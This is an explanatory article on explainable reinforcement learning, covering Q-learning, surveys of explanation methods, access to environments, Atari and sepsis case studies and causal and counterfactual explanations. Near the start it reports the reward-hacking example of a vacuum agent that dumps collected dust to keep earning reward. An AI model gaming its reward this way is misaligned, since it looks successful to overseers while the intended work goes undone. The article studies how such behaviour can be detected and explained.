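# Explainable reinforcement learning: what its methods assume about the environment and how their explanations are tested

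## What it means to explain a reinforcement-learning agent

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with explaining why an agent trained by reward acts as it does. An agent is a program that observes and acts on its surroundings, called the environment. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and reinforcement learning methods adjust the program to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used these methods to train programs that play Go and Atari games, control robots and drive simulated cars, and more recently to tune large language models. Most of these agents store what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, and people can't work out from reading those weights why an agent took a particular action, such as braking a car.

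A developer may need an explanation to check, before deployment, whether an agent relies on some coincidence in its training environment. A doctor needs grounds for trusting an agent's treatment advice before acting on it. Reinforcement learning adds its own reason for wanting explanations, because an agent can earn reward without doing what its designers intended. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. Its reward rises while the floor stays dirty, and anyone who looks only at the reward will think the agent is succeeding.

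### States, actions, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the set-up as a loop. At each step the agent receives some indication of the environment's current state and picks an action, which changes the state and produces a reward. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. When it takes action 2 in state 65 again soon afterwards, it receives 5 units and moves to state 44. Outcomes can therefore be random, but their probabilities stay fixed. The environment's *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for picking an action from what it observes and remembers.

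A Markov decision process puts this into mathematics. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

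G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route is worth slightly more.

For a policy π, V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. The difference Q − V is the *advantage* of the action. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs nothing else to act, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

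Q-learning is a way of obtaining such values from experience. After each step the agent corrects one entry in its table of values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward the agent received to the discounted value of the best action in the state it reached.

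Murphy's smallest example is a corridor of three cells, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the lower exit, next to s₃, pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Start with a table of zeros, and take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent stands in s₃ and moves down. It receives 1 and the episode ends, so there is no future value to add:

Q(s₃, down) ← 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

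In the next episode it moves down from s₂ to s₃. The reward is 0, but the best entry for s₃ now stands at 0.5:

Q(s₂, down) ← 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225

The value of the exit has spread one cell back. With enough repetition the entries for moving down approach 1 in s₃, 0.9 in s₂ and 0.81 in s₁. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, this requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace.

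The agent can use the finished table to choose actions, but the table is a rather poor explanation of them. Its entry for moving down from s₂ is 0.9, which doesn't show that s₃ comes next or that an exit lies beyond it. The update rule used only samples of what happened, not the dynamics. The value also depends on γ, which the designer chose. Murphy points out that with γ = 1, up and down are worth the same in s₂, because the agent can still turn round later and collect the full reward. Explaining an action by its Q-value therefore reflects the designer's choice of γ as well as the corridor itself.

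Real problems have too many states for a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q, or with one that outputs the policy directly, often alongside a second network that estimates V. These estimates can be wrong. Some agents also have no Q-values, which rules out several kinds of explanation for them.

So far the agent has seen the whole state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, it receives only an observation, which omits part of the state that affects what happens next. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same image of a door could come from many places, and each may require a different action. Ideally, the agent would use a belief state, a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done so far, but computing this requires the dynamics and is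 intractable in most cases. Practitioners usually give the policy its last few observations instead, or use a recurrent network that carries a memory forward. An explanation based only on the current image will then miss part of what determined the action.

### Why an agent is not a classifier

A policy takes an input and returns an output, so it can technically be explained in the same way as a classifier, a system that assigns a label to something like a photograph or a loan application. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes a large group of methods that do this, with the state as the input and the action as the label. Gajcin and Dusparic note that researchers have explained agents with saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an input, and with LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for scoring how much each input feature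 contributed to an output. They object that the resulting explanations are incomplete.

They illustrate this with a grid in which an agent must pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one brings a large penalty with some small probability. A user asks why the agent moved right. A good answer could be that the agent picked up the blue key some time ago, or that the blue lock is several moves away in that direction. It could also be that the move leads over ice and the agent's objectives put speed above safety. A list of influential features in the current state gives none of these answers.

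In such answers, "cause" can refer to the agent's past, its goal, or the inputs its network used. If the policy has no memory, the network computes its action from the current state alone, so the earlier pick-up matters only because the state includes the key in hand. The pick-up explains how the agent came to be in this state, and the lock ahead explains why training favoured this move. Both explanations are legitimate, but neither identifies which inputs the network used, and a method that identifies those inputs does not necessarily explain the goal.

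Delayed rewards also make an agent's actions harder to explain. In supervised learning, the method behind most classifiers, each training example comes with its correct answer. A reinforcement-learning agent observes its immediate reward and the next state, but isn't told which action would have been best in the long run. It has to judge the action it just took even though the effects may come much later, a problem Kaelbling and colleagues call temporal credit assignment. Anyone explaining the agent faces the same problem. In the corridor, moving down from s₁ earns no immediate reward, and neither does the next move. Each makes sense only as part of a sequence that ends at the exit.

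The agent's choices also determine which states it encounters. An agent that turns left does not see what was to the right, whereas a classifier's inputs do not normally depend on its previous outputs. The training data therefore shift whenever the policy changes, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the reasons for unstable learning. There is also no natural data set of typical inputs for the trained agent, although LIME and many other methods need one. Researchers usually substitute recorded runs, which cover only the states that the agent's policy visits. Milani and colleagues warn that a simpler policy fitted to such recordings may not be robust in situations that the recordings do not contain.

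### Two meanings of "model-free", and two black boxes

The phrase "model-free" is confusing because it can describe either how the agent learned or how somebody computed the explanation. Kaelbling and colleagues use it for learning. For them, the model consists of the transition function and the reward function. A model-free method, such as Q-learning, learns a policy without learning these functions, while a model-based method learns them first and derives the policy from them. A *model-free explanation*, by contrast, is computed without an environment model, meaning a given or learned description of the dynamics. The agent's own network does not count as an environment model, whether or not anyone can inspect it.

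Whether an explanation uses a model of the environment doesn't depend on whether the agent does. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by Madumal and colleagues that compares two actions using a causal diagram of the environment. Researchers draw the diagram by hand and fit its equations to recorded transitions. They can apply the method to an agent that learned by Q-learning, which gives a model-based explanation of a model-free agent. They can also make a saliency map for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, since the map requires only the agent's inputs and outputs, or at most its network.

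The term "model-agnostic" is also confusing. It means that a method works on any type of agent, so "model" here refers to the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic correctly classify the causal-diagram method as model-agnostic in this sense, but the method requires a model of the environment.

"Black box", meaning something that one can use but not look into, is just as ambiguous. The surveys nearly always use it to mean the agent's network. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), for instance, write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that experts cannot tell how a deep agent perceives its environment or why it picks a particular action. But the environment can be a black box too. It may be a simulator that returns the next state on request but whose code nobody can read, or a hospital ward, where nobody can rerun past events, and there are many levels of access in between. A researcher who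 has every weight of the agent's network can trace how it turned an observation into an action and still not know what would have followed from a different action.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the agent. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what produces the agent's behaviour, and *plausibility* is how convincing a person finds it. Milani and colleagues point to methods that use people's own explanations of actions to rationalise what an agent does. The resulting explanations may well read naturally, since people supplied the examples, but nothing ties them to the network's computation. Milani and colleagues worry that such explanations raise trust in the agent without giving any basis for it.

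The surveys often write "fidelity" for faithfulness, but their definitions don't settle whether an explanation must match only what the agent does or also how it decides. For Milani and colleagues, fidelity measures how faithful the explanation is to the true prediction. For Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is how closely the explanation reflects the agent's true policy or behaviour. Matching what an agent does is easier than matching how it does it. In the corridor, the rule "always move down" agrees with the finished Q-table in every cell, but the agent chooses by comparing two numbers, not by following that rule. Overwriting one entry of the table may make the agent turn round, while the rule still predicts that it will keep going. Agreement on actions is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, and deliberately changing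 the agent's internals can reveal when an explanation matches only its actions.

How unfaithful an explanation can be depends partly on when it is made. A *post hoc* explanation is made after training, for a policy that wasn't designed to be readable. Other policies, such as small decision trees or lists of rules, are readable by design, which the surveys call "intrinsic". Such a policy is its own explanation, which leaves little room for unfaithfulness.

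The usual objection is that simpler models are easier to read but perform worse, which Puiutta and Veith (2020) present as a general trade-off in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. One of their cases fits this only in part. Verma and colleagues used a trained neural network to guide the search for a driving policy written as a short, readable program, then compared the two in a car simulator. The network had faster lap times, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on tracks it had not met in training. The program's inputs were symbolic readings, however, so the comparison provides little evidence about agents that work from camera images.

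### The field since 2020

Work on explaining agents is fairly recent. Milani and colleagues trace the surge of interest to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which began with supervised learning and later included reinforcement learning. Puiutta and Veith classified fifteen methods in their 2020 survey and knew of no earlier overview of the subject. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and could draw on twelve earlier surveys.

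The surveys have not agreed on how to categorize the methods. Puiutta and Veith took their scheme from the literature on classifiers. Most later authors found it too coarse because it ignores rewards, trajectories and everything else specific to agents, and each group then proposed its own.

| Survey | How it sorts the methods |
|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | By scope (one decision or the whole policy) and by timing (readable by design or post hoc) |
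| Milani and colleagues | Features behind an action; training experience and parts of the decision process; long-term behaviour |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model, reward, state, task |
| Cheng and colleagues | Features, states, training data, policy model |
| Saulières | By what the method explains (policy, sequence or action), then by how |

Surveys can classify the same work differently. Puiutta and Veith count Verma's driving program as readable by design, while Milani and colleagues and Saulières class it as a readable stand-in for an existing network. Both views are defensible, since the search for the program used a network as its guide but the finished program drives without it. Surveys also differ on reward decomposition, which splits the reward into named parts, such as speed and safety, and learns a separate Q-value for each. Puiutta and Veith call it a post hoc explanation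 of the whole policy, while Saulières discusses it among explanations of single actions. "Post hoc" seems the wrong label, because the designer has to split the reward before training begins. Qing and colleagues criticise the categories of Milani and colleagues for overlapping, and add that the field lacks standard criteria for what counts as an explanation and how to evaluate one.

Saulières's tally gives the best available picture of what researchers have worked on: 176 works at the policy level, 90 at the level of a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. However, the selection stops at 2024. The policy count also includes 20 papers on hierarchical agents, which split a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those papers focus on making the policy interpretable. Saulières files every readable policy at the policy level, even though a reader can use one to explain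 a single action. The counts also don't measure how well the methods work. Of the 238 works that belong directly to the field, 55 ran a user study.

Even so, 13 is very few. Saulières suspects the influence of research on classifiers, where an explanation covers either one decision or the whole model. A classifier has no sequences to explain, but an agent's behaviour consists almost entirely of them, and the key, the lock and the ice make sense only together.

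## Deciding what to ask and what is known about the environment

Before choosing a method, the explainer has to decide what needs explaining and establish what can be found out about the environment. Suppose a driving agent has just changed lanes. A passenger who asks why may want to know which car it reacted to, why it didn't brake instead, or why it changes lanes so often. The explainer can't tell from the agent's network alone whether braking would have been worse, because that also depends on the traffic.

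### Choosing the explanation target

The *explanation target* is what the explanation has to account for. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines the categories of three surveys into five targets.

| Target | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent take this action at step 82 of episode 137? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of that episode decided how it ended? | 11 |
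| Policy | How does the agent make decisions in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimising? | 3 |
| Learning | Why did training lead to this policy? | 17 |

People who ask why an agent took an action usually have an unstated alternative in mind. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn that burned down. Oxygen and a lit cigarette in the hay both caused the fire, but only the cigarette explains why this barn burned and the neighbouring buildings did not. Similarly, "why did the car overtake?" may mean "why did it overtake rather than stay in its lane?" If the agent's probabilities for overtaking and staying are 0.7 and 0.2, the difference of 0.5 measures how strongly it prefers overtaking but doesn't explain why.

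Sometimes the alternative is a whole plan. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) describes a user who sees a character jump over a skull in a modified version of the game Montezuma's Revenge and asks why it didn't walk left. The answer is that moving left fails when the skull is on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull, the answer is that an attack costs at least 500, while the agent's entire plan costs 20. Both answers depend on how the environment responds, so the method has to sample from a simulator or some other model of the task.

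A user may also ask what the agent expects to happen. Milani and colleagues describe methods that give a predicted future or a comparison, such as an 85% chance of success for one action against 38% for another. None of the five targets fits this question well. Milani and colleagues put such methods under "learning process and MDP", which Rachum and colleagues match to their learning target, but a forecast doesn't explain how training went.

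### Behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues argue that none of the five targets fits a pattern that recurs across episodes. They imagine a music recommender that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. Nothing is wrong with the song, so the system needs to explain how often it plays it, not any single choice. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, since the system otherwise works well.

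They define a *behaviour measure* as any function from policies to numbers:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of policies, and a larger m(π) means that policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. A behaviour in this sense consists of actions, recurs in many episodes, comes in degrees and concerns only certain states or certain parts of the action. For tailgating, they propose

m(π) = E_{o∼D_close} [1 − π(slower | o)]

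where D_close is a fixed set of observations in which the car is near the one ahead, and E stands for the average over that set. If the set contains three observations and the policy slows down in them with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then m(π) = (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5. "Why does the car tailgate?" becomes "why is m(π) high?" Because the calculation uses only the network's outputs, a researcher can differentiate m with respect to the weights and look for training experiences that raised it. Rachum and colleagues outline how three existing methods could do this kind of work, but they did not implement any of them, so there is no evidence yet on how good the explanations would be.

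The result also depends heavily on the chosen observations. A car that pulls out to overtake at 10 metres may score low on a measure of overtaking built from observations at 20 metres. A policy can also act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches. A cautious car that always keeps its distance might therefore score high for tailgating, because its training never covered driving close to another car. To find out how often a car actually tailgates, the explainer needs its visited-state distribution, which is how often the policy reaches each state when it runs. This distribution depends on the environment as well as the agent.

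### The ladder of access to the environment

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) describes three degrees of access to an environment. A *generative model* returns a sample of the next state and reward for any state and action the user chooses. A *local simulator* can return only to states that have already been encountered. With *online access*, the user can only run policies from the environment's usual starting states. A generative model can be used as a local simulator, and a local simulator can be used to provide online access. For explanation, it is useful to add written-out dynamics, which give more access than a generative model, and recorded data, which give less than online access.

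When the dynamics and reward are written out, an explainer can ask which feature of the task led to a behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi that goes somewhere else before it heads for its passenger. The explainer changes the model so that the taxi can drive through walls, retrains the agent and finds that the detour remains. When the explainer removes the need for fuel instead, the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the taxi made the detour for fuel, which the observer didn't know it needed. The method can work with an incomplete model, but it also requires the training algorithm. Its evidence comes from newly trained policies, so it reveals more about the task than about what the original network computed.

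Simulators differ in what they let the explainer change. Asking for an arbitrary state is often impractical in a large problem because, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out, nobody may know which states exist or are plausible. With only a saved copy of the simulator, the explainer can return to an earlier state and try a different action from there. To move an object, the explainer needs a way to edit the state, and the edited state may be one that could never arise in normal play.

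If the simulator only steps forward, an explanation method can still use new episodes and count what happens in them. Some methods also control how an episode begins. *REACT* (2024) describes a method that varies the initial state to produce different behaviour and needs only action probabilities from the agent.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a sample from either logs or a generative model as a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The explainer can choose the state and action only with a generative model, because those in logs were already chosen by someone else. If doctors never withheld a drug from patients in a certain condition, the explainer can't learn from their records what happens to those patients without it. When logs contain only partial observations, two identical entries may also come from different situations.

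| Access to the environment | Questions it can answer | Methods that use it | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out dynamics and reward | How likely is each outcome? Could any policy do better? Which rule of the task led to this behaviour? | Model checking; editing the task and retraining | Exact calculation within the written model |
| Simulator with resets and edits | What would have followed from another action? Would the agent act the same if this object were elsewhere? | Comparisons of plans; counterfactual states | Repeated runs from one state; deliberate changes to the state or rules |
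| Simulator that only steps forward | What does the agent generally do, how often, and with what result? | Summaries of episodes; readable imitations of the policy | New runs of the agent, or of an imitation |
| Logs of full states | Which states go with which actions? What usually followed the recorded actions? | Readable imitations; learned dynamics | Comparison with held-out records; estimates of a policy's return from other people's decisions |
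| Logs of partial observations | Which observations and histories go with which actions? | Feature importance; methods for agents with memory | The same comparisons and estimates, which hidden factors may bias |

Each kind of access is also enough to answer the questions below it in the table. The ranking doesn't indicate how accurate the answers are. If a written-out model is wrong, answers calculated exactly from it can still be wrong about the real environment.

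### Access to the agent

Apart from what is known about the environment, the explainer may have access to the agent's network weights, its Q-values, its action probabilities or only its actions. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) explains a treatment policy with two techniques that need different levels of access. *Feature pruning* sets all the weights leading out of one input to zero, so it requires access to the network. *Permutation importance* shuffles an input's values between observations and measures how the agent's choices change, so it requires only the ability to query the agent. Both can reveal that the policy depends on an input, but calculating how losing that input would affect patients' survival also requires a model of the environment.

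With any of this access to the agent, an explainer can feed it altered inputs, even if their only information about the environment comes from logs. Questions about how the agent learned require other information, such as the experiences used in training, which a finished policy doesn't contain.

### Assumptions that papers often leave unstated

Even with the right access, a method may fail because the environment doesn't meet its assumptions. Four of them are common, and papers often don't mention them:

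- The observation is the full state. Gross is explicit that COOL-MC handles only policies without memory. If a treatment depends on the patient's history, someone has to add that history to the state, which makes the model larger.
- The features have names that people understand. Sreedharan and colleagues note that most methods for producing symbolic explanations after training assume this. Their own method asks the user for concepts, such as "skull on the left", and can report that the list is too short to explain a failure.
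- The reward is known and splits into meaningful parts. In the driving environment that Rachum and colleagues use, a collision costs 1, speed earns up to 0.4 and keeping to the right earns up to 0.1. An explainer can therefore say that the agent accepted some risk of collision for speed. A reward that depends only on whether a patient survives offers no such parts.
- The environment does not change. The hospital data behind Gross's model come from 2001 to 2012, and doctors may treat the same condition differently now.

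### A game agent in an editable emulator

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers, and people have said that the agents aim for the tunnel. Here, the explanation is of a recurring behaviour. A saliency map that highlights the tunnel seems to support the claim, but testing the claim requires tunnels in other places.

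*ToyBox* (2018) describes the standard Atari emulations as functionally black boxes, because viewing or changing their internal state is highly impractical. *HackAtari* (2024) edits the emulator's memory, but somebody must first work out what each part holds. In one game, for example, cells 77 to 86 contain the colours of the cars. The replicated games in *Toybox* (2019) are easier to edit because a researcher can pause one, export its state, edit that state and resume play.

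Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used these replicas in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to shift the bricks sideways and mirror the scene. The strong highlighting did not follow the tunnel, which counts against the idea that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. Blurring or recolouring pixels would have been a weaker test, since the resulting image may not correspond to any state of the game. However, Atrey and colleagues compared saliency maps but not where the ball went. A more direct check would be to run the agent from each altered wall in the same simulator and count how often the ball enters the tunnel.

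*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules, rewards and graphics. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, even though the original game does not store their positions in memory. Agents trained on 15 unmodified games did worse on most of the modified versions, including simplified ones. This suggests that the agents rely on shortcuts, but Delfosse and colleagues warn that some edits change the objective or the best strategy, which makes the scores hard to compare.

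They also say policies don't transfer directly between independently built simulators. If an agent learned in the original emulator, the explainer would have to train another in the editable version, and the explanation would then be about the new agent.

### A treatment policy learned from hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that support blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records to build a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. A language model proposes treatments that resemble clinicians' choices, and a separate network selects among them by estimated long-term value. The explainer has excellent access to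 the agent because it can calculate the exact probability of every treatment. Its access to the environment is at the lowest level, because 20 recorded variables stand in for the patient's condition and the records show outcomes only for treatments that patients received.

Suppose a doctor asks why the policy recommends a high dose of fluid rather than a low one. The explainer can change a recorded blood-pressure reading and see whether the recommendation changes. They can't find out what the low dose would have done for this patient. The closest substitute is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's return from records of other people's decisions. A basic version gives each patient's record the weight

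w = ∏_t π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)

where π is the new policy, μ is an estimate of how clinicians chose, and the product runs over all the decisions in the record. Patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have acted count for more.

These weights can become extreme. The test patients averaged about ten decisions each. If the policy is twice as likely as the clinicians to choose each of ten recorded treatments, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and if it is half as likely each time, the weight is about 0.001. A few patients can then determine almost the whole estimate. Pei and colleagues reduce the problem by capping the ratios and combining them with a learned prediction of outcomes, but the cap affected nearly half of their policy's ratios.

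Pei and colleagues estimate a value of 0.881 for their policy and 0.667 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean better survival. The same estimator gives random treatment a value of −1.498, which is impossible on that scale, while a second estimator gives it +0.395. At another hospital, the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians fell from 0.214 to 0.058, with a 95% interval that included zero. Factors missing from the records may also bias the results. Even a precise estimate of the whole policy's value would not explain why the policy chose a particular dose. The system produces a written rationale, but a separate model writes it after the system chooses a treatment, and Pei and colleagues do not treat it as an account of how the system made that choice.

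An explainer that has only records can build a model of the environment from them. Gross uses a published model derived from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and the same kind of 25-treatment grid. The survival probability can be calculated exactly in this model. It lies between 0.633 and 0.8751 for every policy, and the trained policy reaches the maximum. Gross found that the fluid dose from the previous four hours was the policy's most important input in 93.4% of states. He suspects that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

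Alternatively, the policy may use the previous dose partly to recognise which clinical state a patient is in, because each state in the model is a cluster of patients with one fixed set of 47 values. Either way, relying on the previous dose is harmless inside the model, where the policy already achieves the best possible survival. But real patients differ from their cluster's average, and the model contains no information about how this reliance would affect them.

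## Explaining actions with a model of how the environment changes

In the sepsis example, Gross could calculate a patient's chance of survival because he had a model of how patients move from one state to another. When an explanation relies on such a model, a mistake in the model can make the explanation false without making it look less certain.

The main methods differ in how much somebody has to supply before they can start.

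| Method | What somebody must supply | What the method learns or calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Action-influence graph | Named variables and the arrows between them | The size of each action's effects |
| Learned causal graph | Named variables | The arrows and their strengths |
| Contrastive rollout | An alternative course of action, and a simulator or recorded transitions | Two predicted futures, and the dynamics if there is no simulator |
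| Counterfactual episode | A recorded episode, transition probabilities or data to estimate them, and an assumption about chance | The changes of action that would have improved the outcome |
| Reachable counterfactual state | A simulator that can return to a chosen state | A state in which the agent acts differently, and the actions that lead there |
| Model checking | Written-out dynamics and a property to check | The exact probability that the property holds |

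### A causal graph drawn by hand

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the causal-diagram method mentioned earlier. Its main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an army to destroy the other's. A person first draws a graph of nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each arrow belongs to an action. For instance, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of army units only when the agent trains units. The arrows end at two variables that stand for reward, the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed.

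The method then estimates the size of the effects. It stores transitions during training and, for each variable, fits a regression equation for each action that influences it. For example, a transition in which the agent built a supply depot updates only that action's equation, which relates the number of depots to the number of workers.

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. Long chains would overwhelm the reader, so the explanation includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the reward, and the reward itself.

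Answering "Why didn't you build barracks?" requires a second chain. In the worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. The method uses its equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would have been the right choice. Those conditions differ from the current state only in having 3 supply depots instead of 1. A template turns this difference into an explanation, roughly that the agent aims for more depots so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

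The goal in that sentence comes from the person who drew the graph. The agent supplies the action, and the games it has played supply the data for the equations, but the method never examines how the network chose the action. An agent that built a depot every two minutes regardless of its army would get the same explanation. A missing arrow is just as hard to notice. If the agent had learned to place depots to block the enemy's path but the graph had no arrow for that, the method would still explain the depot by the size of the army.

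Madumal and colleagues tested their graphs by using them to predict the agent's next action. They picked the action whose variable was furthest from the value its equation predicted. With linear equations, this was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but in five standard test environments accuracy ranged from 83.8% for balancing a pole to 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the method can't handle properly. Even the high score is evidence only that the graph fits the agent's choices, and its arrows could still misrepresent how the game works.

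They also showed game clips to 120 people in four equal groups and asked them to predict the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. People who saw the causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, compared with 8.97 for those who saw explanations based on relevant variables and 8.53 for those who saw none. Both differences were statistically significant. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so watching the clips without an explanation barely helped people predict. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust in the agent.

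### Causal graphs learned from data

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the arrows from recorded games, although experts still choose the variables. In its main example, the small strategy game MicroRTS, the variables are the numbers of each type of unit and building on each side. For every ordered pair of variables, the method fits a model that predicts the change in one from the current value of the other, accounting for the remaining variables. It then alters the supposed cause in the fitted model, holds the rest fixed and measures how the prediction changes. It draws an arrow if the central 95% of the estimated effects lie on one side of zero.

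Such an arrow represents a real effect only if the variables include everything that influences both of its ends. Zhang and colleagues assume this condition holds, but unit counts omit the units' positions and damage. Suppose the agent tends to train archers just when its other units have surrounded the enemy's heavy units. The heavy units will disappear soon after the archers arrive, and the graph may show the archers as a cause even if they had no part in it.

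The graph also depends on how strict the test is. In one game state, the graph had negative arrows in both directions between the agent's ranged and heavy units, which Zhang and colleagues read as a trade-off in what the agent produces. In the graph for the games as a whole, both arrows vanish when the required interval rises from 95% to 99%. Raising it from 90% to 95% already removes the arrow from the agent's bases to its workers and the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units. Under the game's rules, bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units, so the missing arrow from bases to workers may mean only that the number of bases hardly varied in the recorded games.

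Zhang and colleagues measure fidelity by how often the graph predicts the agent's action, and compare it with two simple models that predict the action directly from the state:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

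The test includes only cases where the graph has an arrow leading to the action. On these cases, a decision tree with no causal content is more accurate in CartPole and comes within six points in every other environment, so this kind of accuracy can't establish that the arrows are causal. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour, not as accounts of the network's computation. In a study with eight experienced players, people answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the graphs, and four of eight with earlier game states and feature-importance scores instead.

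### Running the agent's choice against the alternative

A more direct way to answer "why this rather than that?" is to run both and compare the results, which is called a contrastive rollout. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use the example of an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The method turns the suggestion into a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user asked about:

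Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the agent's own values, and Q_I contains the bonus, which fades as the agent moves away from the starting state. The method simulates both policies in a model of the environment for a fixed number of steps. Classifiers trained in advance translate the states into phrases such as "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur on only one of the two paths.

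The model can be given, or a separate learner can fit it while the agent trains. For a random environment, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. This gives one clear sequence of events but can hide a serious risk. If each of ten steps carries a 5% chance of falling into a trap, the most probable path contains no fall, yet the agent falls in about 40% of runs. Running the model many times and reporting the proportion of falls would reveal this risk, provided the model includes the 5% chance. If the agent never fell into the trap during training, a learned model may put the chance at zero, and then none of the simulated runs will include a fall.

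The alternative also has to lead to a meaningfully different outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents a method that shows the outcomes of the agent's action and of one alternative, which can be viewed alongside a breakdown of the reward. One limitation discussed in the paper is that changing a single action often has a negligible effect or one that the agent can easily reverse. For example, if the alternative shows a car staying in its lane for one step and then overtaking anyway, the passenger still doesn't know why it overtook. Making the agent follow the alternative for more steps helps, but the explanation then relies on more of the model's predictions.

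### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Rollouts show what tends to follow an action. A doctor reviewing a patient who got worse may instead want to know what would have happened to that patient, whose actual course reveals something about how they respond to treatment. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, answer this kind of question with a *structural causal model*, which writes each step as

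s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t)

Here the noise, u_t, represents the effect of chance on the step, so the current state, the action and u_t together determine the next state. The method first works out which values of the noise are compatible with what happened. It then keeps those values, changes the action and calculates the new outcome. If it drew new noise instead, any difference between the two episodes could be due to the new action or to chance. With the original noise, repeating the original actions always reproduces the original episode.

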